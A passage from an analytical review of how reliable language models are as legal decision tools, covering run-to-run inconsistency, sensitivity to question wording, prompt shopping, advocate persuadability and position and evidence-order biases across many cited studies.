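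The strict score may also account for part of the gap between types of task. A long task has more places where the reasoning can differ than a multiple-choice question does. If a task has five parts and each comes out the same way 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five will match only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Some of the drop from simple to complex tasks could therefore occur even if the model were as consistent on each part of a complex task as on a simple one.

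At 1,000 repeats per task, 12,000 runs cover at most a dozen tasks. That many repeats can measure a model's consistency on each task precisely, but a dozen tasks are too few to establish how consistent it is on legal analysis in general, because another dozen might have produced quite different ranges.

The knowledge result shows that repeating an identical prompt can produce the same conclusion when the question has a settled answer and the model knows it, though the wording of a long answer will almost always differ. Lee Peoples, whose study of models from spring 2024 is the subject of the Jotwell review, made a common overstatement in writing that researchers who repeat a prompt will never get the same response.

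### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

Temperature 0 makes the software take the highest-scoring token, but the scores themselves can change between runs because a chip rounds as it adds, so the order of addition affects the total. For speed, the chip splits long lists of numbers into chunks, adds the chunks in parallel and then combines the subtotals. The split depends partly on how many other requests are in the same batch. When the top two tokens are almost tied, a different split can change which one the software picks, and the model then bases the rest of its answer on that token.

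Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that the individual calculations can be perfectly repeatable as long as the batch is the same. But the batch changes, and most services lack *batch invariance*, the property that a request gets the same output whichever other requests share its batch. A lawyer who sends the same prompt twice can't see or control the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relies on this work and calls the simpler explanation many engineers used to give incomplete. In that explanation, outputs vary because parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order, which changes how results are rounded.

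Longer answers are more likely to change. Suppose rounding replaces one token in every 10,000. An answer of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one replacement about 10% of the time, and an answer of 5,000 tokens about 39% of the time. Most replacements would affect only the phrasing. A few would come at a point where the analysis could go either way, such as the word after "the lessons are".

Reusing earlier work on a server, as well as batching, can change a model's answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this without batching by sending requests one at a time. If a new prompt begins with text that the server has recently processed, the server can reuse the stored results and compute only the rest. This changes how many tokens it processes in one pass, which changes the rounding. Someone who asks the same question again may therefore get a different answer partly because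 the server stored results from the first request. The effect grows with *quantization*, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that answers may also vary because a cloud service may send identical requests to servers whose hardware does arithmetic slightly differently. They could not check this, because the companies do not reveal how they run their models. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites research in which benchmark scores moved by as much as 16.6 points when only the software serving the model changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some programs let parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the result can vary even when the batch stays the same.

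### The price of identical answers

Engineers have already eliminated inconsistency when the same prompt is repeated, for models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times on one prompt and got the same answer, word for word, every time. It had rewritten the main calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch. The National Law Review article is therefore too pessimistic in calling it virtually impossible to eliminate inconsistency completely from top models under current conditions.

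*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this caused a slowdown of about 61.5% in the first version and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adapted it. Even a few requests for repeatable answers could substantially slow a service with many users. When *LLM-42* (2026) added a single request that needed a repeatable answer to a batch, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why providers mostly used repeatable modes for debugging and verification. Its alternative generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes any part that fails, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need a repeatable answer.

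Newer methods make a model's output repeatable with less delay. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that each stage always has the same shape, which lets most of the fast calculations stay in place. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes only the few batch-dependent values that determine which calculation the software picks. On two open models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. A court or agency running its own model could reasonably accept a delay of 4% to 17%.

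Even with batch invariance, the software still picks tokens at random if the temperature is above 0, so the operator also has to fix the seed. *The Token Not Taken* treats batch effects and sampling as separate problems with separate solutions. A customer of a commercial service may be unable to apply either solution, since only the provider controls how its servers batch requests and some current models ignore the temperature setting.

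Identical output also helps Rivera less than it seems to. Suppose the model is almost evenly divided about the piano lessons, and repeatable serving happens to produce a verdict for Holt. Holt will win every time anyone submits exactly that text. Stability is 100%, but an extra space at the end of the prompt might have produced a verdict for Rivera, so the operator has in effect tossed a coin once and kept the result. A tester could no longer discover how close the decision was by repeating the prompt, and would have to make a harmless change to it, such as adding a random string.

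### Close questions or faulty models?

If a model gives both answers to a question on which judges split, the inconsistency may just reflect unsettled law. The best evidence for this is the expert review by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, which found no unsound analysis in the pairs of opposite answers. One of their questions concerns a Colorado law on records of traffic and alcohol charges. The law withheld names and addresses from anyone who planned to use them for direct advertising, and two lawyers and the director of a treatment program challenged it as a restriction on speech. A central issue was whether the restriction went further than necessary to serve the state's interest. The models answered no when they upheld the law and yes when they struck it down. Stability was 60% for GPT-4o, 55% for Claude 3.5 and 50% for Gemini 1.5.

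Neither answer is clearly a mistake when the legal standard is that vague. Mik had made the general point a year earlier that if a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of a model's differing answers may be viable.

But if the closeness of the law were the main cause, the same questions should have troubled all three models, and mostly they did not. With completely unrelated instability, we would expect

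500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504 ≈ 11.5

questions to be unstable for all three. The actual number was 24. The correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from only 0.12 to 0.18. Nor did the 24 questions share an obvious theme. Ten involved criminal matters, but so does much of the federal appeals courts' work. Longer questions were no less stable for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, and only slightly less stable for Gemini.

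The true overlap is probably larger than these figures suggest, because 20 runs miss many questions on which a model rarely changes its verdict. Weak overlap is not proof of a defect either, since two good lawyers may find different cases difficult if one gives more weight to privacy and the other to free speech. But instability does depend heavily on the model, and testing GPT-4o would have helped little in predicting which questions Claude would answer inconsistently. A steady answer also doesn't show that the law is clear. Claude 3.5 named the same winner in all 20 runs on 89% of these questions, all of which had divided a panel of judges.

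*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more favorable, reporting that results converged across model families, settings and prompt variations, and that people disagreed with one another far more than the models did. The two findings are compatible because models can agree on most questions, as they did on 70% to 79% of the split appeals, while each gives inconsistent answers on a different minority. *Generative Gap Filling* also points out that a model's uncertainty can be measured, which would let lawyers decide when to rely on it. But this requires repeating the question, and a user who asks once sees only a confident memo.

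Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence of a defect in the model on tasks where experts agree. In *From Judgments to Issues*, two human annotators reached 88.1% agreement on the legal issues in a set of judgments and 97.1% on the legal sources cited for them. Agreement between two runs of the model was only 78.3% on issues and 73.2% on sources. The question of which sources a court cited has a clear answer, so vague law cannot explain why the model's list differed between runs. The study attributes a substantial part of the gap between the model and the annotators to this randomness.

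The contract labels in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* had correct answers too. Gemini-3.5-Flash labeled 30 items 12 times each, under four ways of requesting the output. It gave the same label every time on 25 of them, including four where that label was wrong. On the other five the label changed at least once, and each change involved an error because only one label could be correct. Inconsistency is harder to classify as error in the research tasks of the 12,000-run study, because two memos can cite different cases for the same proposition and both be good research. Consistency below 26% on those tasks is therefore not necessarily a serious fault.

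Even within one dispute, a model's runs can disagree either because the legal text is vague or because the model is unreliable. The vague wording of Rivera's lease may explain why runs disagree about whether teaching six piano pupils counts as a business. But if they disagree about which clause Holt relied on, the model has made an error, because anyone can look that up in the lease.

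## Does the wording of the question change the answer?

Whether Rivera's six pupils make a "business" depends partly on what people usually mean by that word. American judges give this *ordinary meaning* a lot of weight when they read contracts and statutes. They look for it in dictionaries, large collections of text and their own intuitions. *Prompting from the bench* quotes a remark by Chief Justice John Roberts that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. A language model seems to be a cheap substitute for that poll, but anyone who consults one has to choose the wording of the question, just as a pollster does.

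### Why judges began asking

Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court, brought the idea into case law in 2024. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden "cap", and the parties disagreed over whether this was "landscaping" under Snell's insurance policy. In a separate opinion, which EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces, Newsom very tentatively suggested that judges consider whether models might inform their answers to such questions.

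Dictionaries had not helped Newsom much with the meaning of "landscaping." As Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman recount in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Newsom tried several tests and found a counterexample to each. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep the basement dry. Newsom had once regraded a yard and thought of it as landscaping. So Newsom asked chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" The answers could not have decided the case, which was resolved on other grounds. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" them. This time Newsom collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common.

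Newsom's main reason was that models learn from a large and varied body of text, from novels to comment threads. The argument is that a model trained on this text can predict how ordinary people use a word. If so, small changes to the question shouldn't matter. A model that can predict how people use "landscaping" should reach the same conclusion whether someone asks if the trampoline is covered or if it is not covered.

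### Nine versions of one question

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 short insurance disputes that Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) had built from 46 real-world policy scenarios in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*. Each dispute came with about 30 answers from ordinary English speakers. Purushothama and colleagues gave every dispute to 15 models in nine versions that differed only in the wording of the final question. The table shortens that wording slightly, and the John it mentions is a contractor in a dispute modeled on *Snell*. The last column shows how often a model's verdict on each version differed from its own majority verdict across the nine.

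| Final question | Answer that means "covered" | Went against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
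| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A | 39% |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B | 24% |

Fifteen models and 138 disputes make 2,070 model-dispute pairs. The model reached the same verdict under all nine versions of the question in only nine of these pairs, five of which involved GPT-4. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce about eight unanimous pairs on average.

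The researchers made each model answer immediately and took whichever verdict had the higher probability as the next token, so chance did not cause these flips. The noise floor, which complicates most paraphrase tests, is therefore close to zero.

It is less obvious that the flips show sensitivity to wording. A model could ignore the dispute, answer "yes" to every yes-or-no question and pick A from both lists. Going by the middle column, it would find John covered in five versions and not covered in four. A model that always answered "no" would also split five to four, whichever letter it preferred. The small instruction-tuned Llama-1B does not react to wording, in particular to the word "not". It split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, which is what we would see if it barely read the question.

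The same failure may explain the shifts of more than 40 percentage points in Llama-70B's rate of "covered" verdicts when the researchers replaced "do you agree that John is covered" with "do you agree that John is not covered". The instruction-tuned version nearly always agreed with the second statement. A tendency to agree with any statement would produce that result regardless of the insurance question.

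### How far the inference reaches

Unanimity across nine versions is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual verdict 90% of the time, independently in each version, would be unanimous on only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of disputes. A fairer measure is how often two of the nine versions, picked at random, lead to opposite verdicts. Calculated from the published counts, this rate is 47% for all the models together, barely better than the 50% expected from coin tosses. GPT-4's rate is 31%, which is much better than the rest but still not good.

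Some of the versions are also hard for people. As Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge, most readers have to stop and think about what "no" means in reply to "do you disagree that John is not covered?" We can't say how much worse the models are, because the human participants saw only one of the nine versions, a plain one. But convoluted grammar doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. The two "disagree" questions, the negated "agree" question and the first list of options produced two-thirds of the minority verdicts. The other five versions are fairly plain, yet they gave a unanimous verdict in only 33% of cases. Coin flips would be unanimous in 6%, so the models were not simply guessing. The 33% is an average that includes models that answer "yes" to nearly everything. Those models can't be unanimous, because "yes" to the plain negative question gives the opposite verdict.

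All nine versions opened with the same instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand one particular term, and this opening may matter as much as the ending. In one dispute, Belinda's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Belinda, a sculptor, fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. GPT-4 strongly favored "covered", while only 17% of people did. The opening directed attention to "internal source", which a bathtub plainly is, and away from the more obvious doubt about whether paint is water. Nobody tested whether a different opening would have changed GPT-4's verdict.

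The most serious limitation is the choice of models. GPT-4 is the only one that came close to a commercial product, and it predates 2025. Several of the others were base models. The researchers chose lightly trained models on purpose, because Newsom's argument rests on how much text models learn from. The results count against that argument, but they are much weaker evidence of what a judge would get from a chatbot now, since current models usually reason before they answer and these had to answer immediately.

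### Ten thousand paraphrases and a few deliberate edits

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested how rewording five questions affected models' answers. The questions came from Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2023), which argued that models could help courts read contracts. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, rewording the scenario and the question as well as the disputed term. For each paraphrase, Choi compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers. Choi concluded that models' judgments are "highly sensitive" to phrasing, to how the researcher processes the output, and to the choice of model.

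With 2,000 wordings per question, the spread of answers to each is well established. But there are only five questions, and some of the paraphrases differ a lot from the original, as Purushothama and colleagues point out. If a paraphrase changes what the scenario means, a different answer may be correct.

These probabilities can also shift a long way without changing the verdict. If a model gives "covered" a probability of 95% under one wording and 60% under another, it is sensitive to wording, but its more likely answer is the same both times. In an experiment outside law, when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced ratings on a five-point scale to pass or fail, 58.6% of the wording effect disappeared. The shift can still matter to the parties, because a service that samples its answers would find against coverage in 5% of runs under the first wording and 40% under the second.

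Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, subtly edited the questions Newsom had asked about landscaping and physical restraint to get the opposite judgment, and succeeded. This shows that someone who wants a different answer can find one without asking an obviously loaded question. It can't show how often an innocent rewording changes the answer, because there were only two questions and the edits were chosen for their effect. Nielsen and colleagues also describe Newsom's approach in *Snell* as brittle, even though it looked careful.

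### What newer models do

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Sense and Sensitivity* (Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. They collected new human judgments on similar insurance disputes and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. According to the summary in *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, although the follow-up tried fewer versions of the question. The near-total inconsistency in the first experiment therefore does not show that reasoning models are equally inconsistent.

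Experiments on other tasks suggest the same. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 logic problems in equivalent wordings that used "in front of" and "behind". Allowing a little reasoning instead of none raised the share of pairs with matching answers by 16.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that a model that reasons can first work out what the question means, so both wordings lead it to the same intermediate step. But even at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got 94% of the original problems and only 65% of the reworded ones right on very long chains of relations, which were also presented differently from the other problems.

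*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested a task closer to legal work. It asked models to decide whether texts broke a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict 6.3% of the time when the researchers repeated the same request, and no more often when they reworded the policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 118 of 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. Changing the rule therefore affected the verdicts far more than rewording it did, which is close to what we would want from a judge. The paper still rates the model "fragile" because nearly a third of its changed verdicts were on clear cases where only the wording of the policy had changed. But since rewording caused no more changes than repetition did, many of these are probably run-to-run instability.

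Prompt wording seems to have almost no effect on answers to questions with one right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used questions from the US law school admission test, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on 1,037 questions whether it got no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed output format. Similar scores can hide changed answers, but any question whose answer changed must have been answered wrongly at least once, so at most about 2.8% of the answers can have changed between any two conditions. However, the test measures reasoning and reading rather than contested law, and role prompts can reverse a model's advice on a contract.

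A test of this kind is still missing for hard legal questions and the models that judges and lawyers now use. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the most recent Gemini was the most stable of the 16 models they ranked and that an older one was near the bottom, though newer models are not always steadier in the same way. They also found that a sensitivity measured through one piece of software did not carry over to another, so a court would have to test the setup it uses.

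Robustness also doesn't show that an answer matches ordinary meaning. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) distinguish the gap between a model's answers on different occasions from the gap between its answers and what people understand the words to mean. GPT-5 with reasoning narrowed the first gap, but its correlation with human judgments was still weak. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable were more uniform than people's and leaned toward governments and corporations. A consistent model with that bias would give the same skewed answer however the question was phrased.

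Arbel and Hoffman reply in *Generative Gap Filling* that the second gap can be measured where a right answer exists. They hid a negotiated term in a real contract and asked people and models to predict it. Practicing lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. Varying the prompts made little difference, but when the researchers rewrote a contract to favor the other side, the predictions changed accordingly. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general knowledge of how deals work, and the rest from the particular contract. That helps explain why varying the prompts mattered little, because what is typical in the market doesn't depend on how someone words a question. Where the parties had chosen an unusual term, accuracy fell to about 60%.

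### Prompt shopping

If the answer depends on the wording, someone with an interest in the outcome can try several wordings and report only the answer that helps them, which is called *prompt shopping*. In the nine-version experiment, GPT-4 gave both verdicts on 133 of the 138 disputes. In any of those 133, the insurer and the policyholder could each have picked a version and truthfully told the court that GPT-4's answer supported their side. A judge might well be suspicious of "do you disagree that John is not covered?", but might not suspect a plain question, even if the lawyer had tried five others first.

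A lawyer can often get even a rare answer by trying several wordings. If only 10% of reasonable wordings give the answer the lawyer wants, there is a 65% chance that ten wordings chosen at random will include at least one that does, and an 88% chance with 20 wordings. A script could try 20 wordings in a minute.

Judges can shop for an answer without acting in bad faith. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen where judges made up their minds first and then prompted a model to justify the decision. If the answer is unhelpful, a judge in that position will naturally suspect that the question was badly phrased and try again until the answer looks right.

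Judges can also pick and choose among dictionaries. Martínez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, asks whether courts cite them to find ordinary meaning or to justify a result they already prefer. Arbel and Hoffman argue, as part of their case for models, that models only have to be harder to misuse than such alternatives. The comparison is closer than critics tend to allow, but the evidence so far favors dictionaries. The number of respectable dictionaries is limited, their editors wrote the definitions before the dispute began, and an opponent can check both the definitions a brief cites and those it leaves out. A lawyer can write any number of prompts with the dispute in mind, and the discarded ones leave no public record.

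One advantage of models over dictionaries is that an opponent can test a model's answer by rewording the question. If a party says that a model considers the trampoline to be landscaping, the other side can run 200 paraphrases and might show that it said so in 110 of them. This test requires the first party to disclose the exact model, settings and prompt. Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of disputed terms from decided cases, and argues that under controlled conditions models can track ordinary usage at least as well as courts. Those conditions included a fixed yes-or-no question, whereas a party looking for a favorable answer would vary the wording.

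Arbel and Hoffman propose that contracts name the model to consult in a dispute. Such a clause would stop the parties from shopping for a favorable model, but they could still shop for a favorable prompt unless the contract also fixed the question, and parties rarely know in advance which word they will dispute. They could instead agree on the wording after the dispute arises and before either side has seen an answer. They would also need to agree on how many runs count, because a party who gets an unfavorable answer can send the same prompt again and, on a close question, may get the opposite verdict.

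## Do the order of the arguments and the skill of the advocate change the outcome?

Even if Holt and Rivera agree on the exact question to put to a model, each side writes its own argument, and one has to come first. The order should make no difference. Skill is harder to assess, because a lawyer who spots clause 9 ought to improve Rivera's chances. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, explain that a judge must be open to persuasion to give the parties a real hearing, but one who is too easily persuaded leaves the decision to the better advocate.

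### Two advocates and a judge

To find out where models fall between these extremes, Suttle and Lillis staged 24,000 small trials based on 15 split appeals. Five were US cases from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. The other ten were the five most recent split decisions from each of two courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, using only the facts and the legal question. It then wrote five more per side after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which brought the total across all models to 1,200.

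For each trial, the researchers drew a case at random and one argument for each side, always by different advocates. A judge model read the facts, the legal question and both arguments, reasoned step by step and named a winner. Each of the 20 judge configurations received the same 1,200 trials. Some configurations were the same model with more or less reasoning.

Because chance decided which advocate argued which side, an advocate should win about half its trials if the judge's decision doesn't depend on who wrote the argument. *Pairwise persuadability* measures the distance from that even split:

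p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. If two advocates meet 100 times and one wins 75, the score is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. It is 0 when they win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins, so adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate. Averaging over all six pairs of advocates, weighted by how often they met, gives a judge's *population persuadability*.

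Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of trials. The highest rate was with DeepSeek-chat, an open model, as the judge. When the judge was a large closed model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1), the range was 66% to 79%. If Holt's lawyer used GPT-5.1 and Rivera relied on GPT-4o, that difference alone could matter a great deal on a close question.

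The scores somewhat exaggerate small effects, because the formula counts any imbalance as persuadability and two equally good advocates will rarely split their trials evenly. With about 100 trials per pair, chance alone would give a population score of about 0.04, half the lowest score in the experiment. For every configuration, though, the researchers' significance tests rule out chance as the whole explanation.

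Lawyers make a difference in human courts too. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where one in five defendants too poor to hire a lawyer was randomly assigned a public defender and the rest got appointed private lawyers. Compared with the private lawyers, public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19% and the probability of a life sentence by 62%. But a defense lawyer also investigates, finds witnesses and negotiates pleas, so these figures aren't comparable with the effect of 300 words of argument on fixed facts. A fair comparison would give experienced judges the same written arguments, a test Suttle and Lillis leave to future work.

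### What a low score can mean

When a judge's score is near zero, every advocate wins about half the time. The judge may favor the same side of a case regardless of who argues it, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and so choose more or less at random.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest population score, at 0.08 to 0.09, but this probably reflects an inability to compare arguments rather than independent judgment. The researchers checked whether each judge favored one party in a given case, whoever was arguing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, had a statistically significant preference in 12 or 13 of the 15 cases, depending on whether the advocates had seen the real lawyers' arguments. GPT-5-nano had one in only six or eight. It was also among the easiest to sway when it saw an argument for only one side.

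Giving GPT-5-nano more reasoning raised its persuadability from 0.08 to 0.135 in the trials where advocates had seen the real arguments. This may well be an improvement, because a judge has to recognize the better argument before it can respond to it. No other comparison of reasoning levels showed a significant difference, though more reasoning went with slightly lower persuadability in five of the six comparisons among the large closed models.

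Claude favored the party that won in court in fewer than half of the cases where it had a significant preference. This is weak evidence that Claude was wrong, because these appeals had divided the judges.

### Better law or better prose?

A high score is not necessarily a fault either, since GPT-5.1 may win by finding stronger legal points as well as by writing more smoothly.

To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against a copy of itself, where only one copy was given the real lawyers' arguments. They did the same with GPT-5.1 and put both contests before four judges. The copy with the lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content does have some effect. However, its win rates were only 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was significant on its own. In the main experiment, giving all the advocates the real arguments barely narrowed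 the gaps between them. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 configurations, but never significantly. So access to the lawyers' points doesn't explain most of the stronger advocates' success. They may have developed the same points better, which a judge could properly reward, or they may just have sounded more convincing.

The researchers also asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. Models may respond to features that lawyers consider unimportant, but the graduates' ratings are a poor standard for judging the models, because the two agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance.

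Making more arguments helped with some judges and hurt with others. The advocate who made more separate arguments won 55% to 59% of the time when the four Qwen configurations judged, but only 43% to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro did. Neither tendency is easy to defend, since an extra argument may be essential or may be padding. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could adjust the number of arguments in the brief to suit it.

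Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. In Rivera's case, "regular lessons for a fee are a business" would be expected to do better than "the clause exists to keep customers out of the stairwell". But Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. The weak position would then explain both the choice of argument and the defeat.

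Emotional appeals by defendants may make verdicts harsher. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant asked for sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same, but for 15 of the 20 models the statement made verdicts more severe on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, chose a harsher verdict with the statement in 14% of comparisons and a lighter one in 8%.

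Some of those harsher verdicts may have been correct. In one of Wu's examples, a woman accused of killing her partner tells the jury that he came at her with a bottle and that she "reacted". Her statement supports self-defense, but it also comes close to admitting the stabbing, and a juror should take an admission into account. Wu also did not rerun unchanged cases as a control, so some of the changes in both directions are probably noise.

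### Changing who goes first

A longer version of the two-advocate paper, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tests the effect of order by rerunning the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The researchers chose this pair because it had the largest gap in skill. If the stronger argument can lose its advantage by going second instead of first, order probably matters for closer matches too.

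Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Chance could explain some of these changes, up to a noise floor of 2p(1−p), where p is how often a judge gives its most common answer when it decides the cases several times without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so chance could change at most 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 6% of its verdicts, but 18% changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so chance could change up to 15% of its verdicts, more than the 11% that changed.

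In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, which imply 116 pairs of trials per judge.

| Judge | Verdicts changed | Most that chance would explain | First side won both times | Second side won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 15% | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 13% | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18% | 6% | 3 | 18 |
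| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 22% | 20% | 2 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24% | 21% | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 11% | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 40% | 35 | 32 |

The chance figures are upper limits because they would be lower if a model's instability were concentrated in a few cases. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance figure could be anywhere from 8% to 15%. The observed 11% falls inside that range, so this experiment gives no good evidence that order affected Gemini. GPT-5-nano was at the other extreme, with verdicts about as consistent between the two orders as coin tosses would be.

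The control is imperfect because the repeated runs contained no arguments. Two good arguments might bring a case closer to a tie and make the verdict change by chance more often, while one strong and one weak argument might settle the case and make chance changes rarer. A better control would repeat each trial with the same arguments in the same order.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that in almost all configurations, reversing the order of the arguments caused substantially more variation than repeating the question. Their conclusion is too strong, because two runs can disagree almost twice as often as a single run departs from the usual answer. In five of the 20 configurations, chance could explain the number of verdicts that changed.

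Claude Haiku's 22% rate of changed verdicts is barely above what chance could produce, but the changes show a clear bias toward the side presented second, which won both times in 23 of the 25 changed pairs.

Suttle and Lillis report significant position bias in eight configurations, three favoring the first party and five the second, but their published figures support only seven. The eighth was Gemini 3 Pro, which its provider withdrew before the follow-up. The figures for its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, show no significant preference.

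On the other hand, their statistical test misses some bias because it treats a judge's 232 verdicts as independent. When the same party wins in both orders, the pair adds one win to each position, so only pairs in which the winner changes can reveal a preference. Testing those pairs alone raises the number of configurations found to be biased to 12, including both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge with no preference for either position would produce a split as uneven as Sonnet's 18 to 3 less than once in 600 tries. Even this test somewhat overstates the evidence, because all the trials come from the same 15 cases.

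Running the same prompt many times in one order would not expose such a habit. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on comparing pairs of chatbot answers, which is a different task from deciding a case. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement between repeated runs but had some of the strongest position biases. Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

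Newer models were not always less biased. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.4 points from an even split and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.8 points away. But GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, worse than the much older GPT-4o at 4.5. A model's bias may also vary with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split when comparing chatbot answers and 9.1 points away in the legal trials. A court therefore can't rely on a general-purpose test to rule out position bias in its own cases.

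People also have position biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges of debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first helped a debater considerably more than being right, and the judges did little better than guessing when averaged over both orders.

### The same evidence in reverse

Order can also matter within a single account of the evidence. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) found that older models tended to favor whichever party's evidence came last. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) later compared two models with people on the same material.

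The six cases were simplified versions of real Polish criminal cases. Each began with the charge, followed by one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, in either order. The reader then rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the conditions, the reader also gave a rating after the first passage.

In probability theory, the order in which someone learns the evidence shouldn't affect their conclusion. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, the incriminating evidence multiplies them by 6, and the exonerating evidence divides them by 3. The final odds are 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of guilt, whichever evidence comes first.

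The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defense attorneys and 40 people without legal training, reported in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025). Bessis and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on an English translation of the experiment, 720 times each. The table gives the average final ratings.

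| Who rated | Ratings requested | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Preliminary and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Preliminary and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
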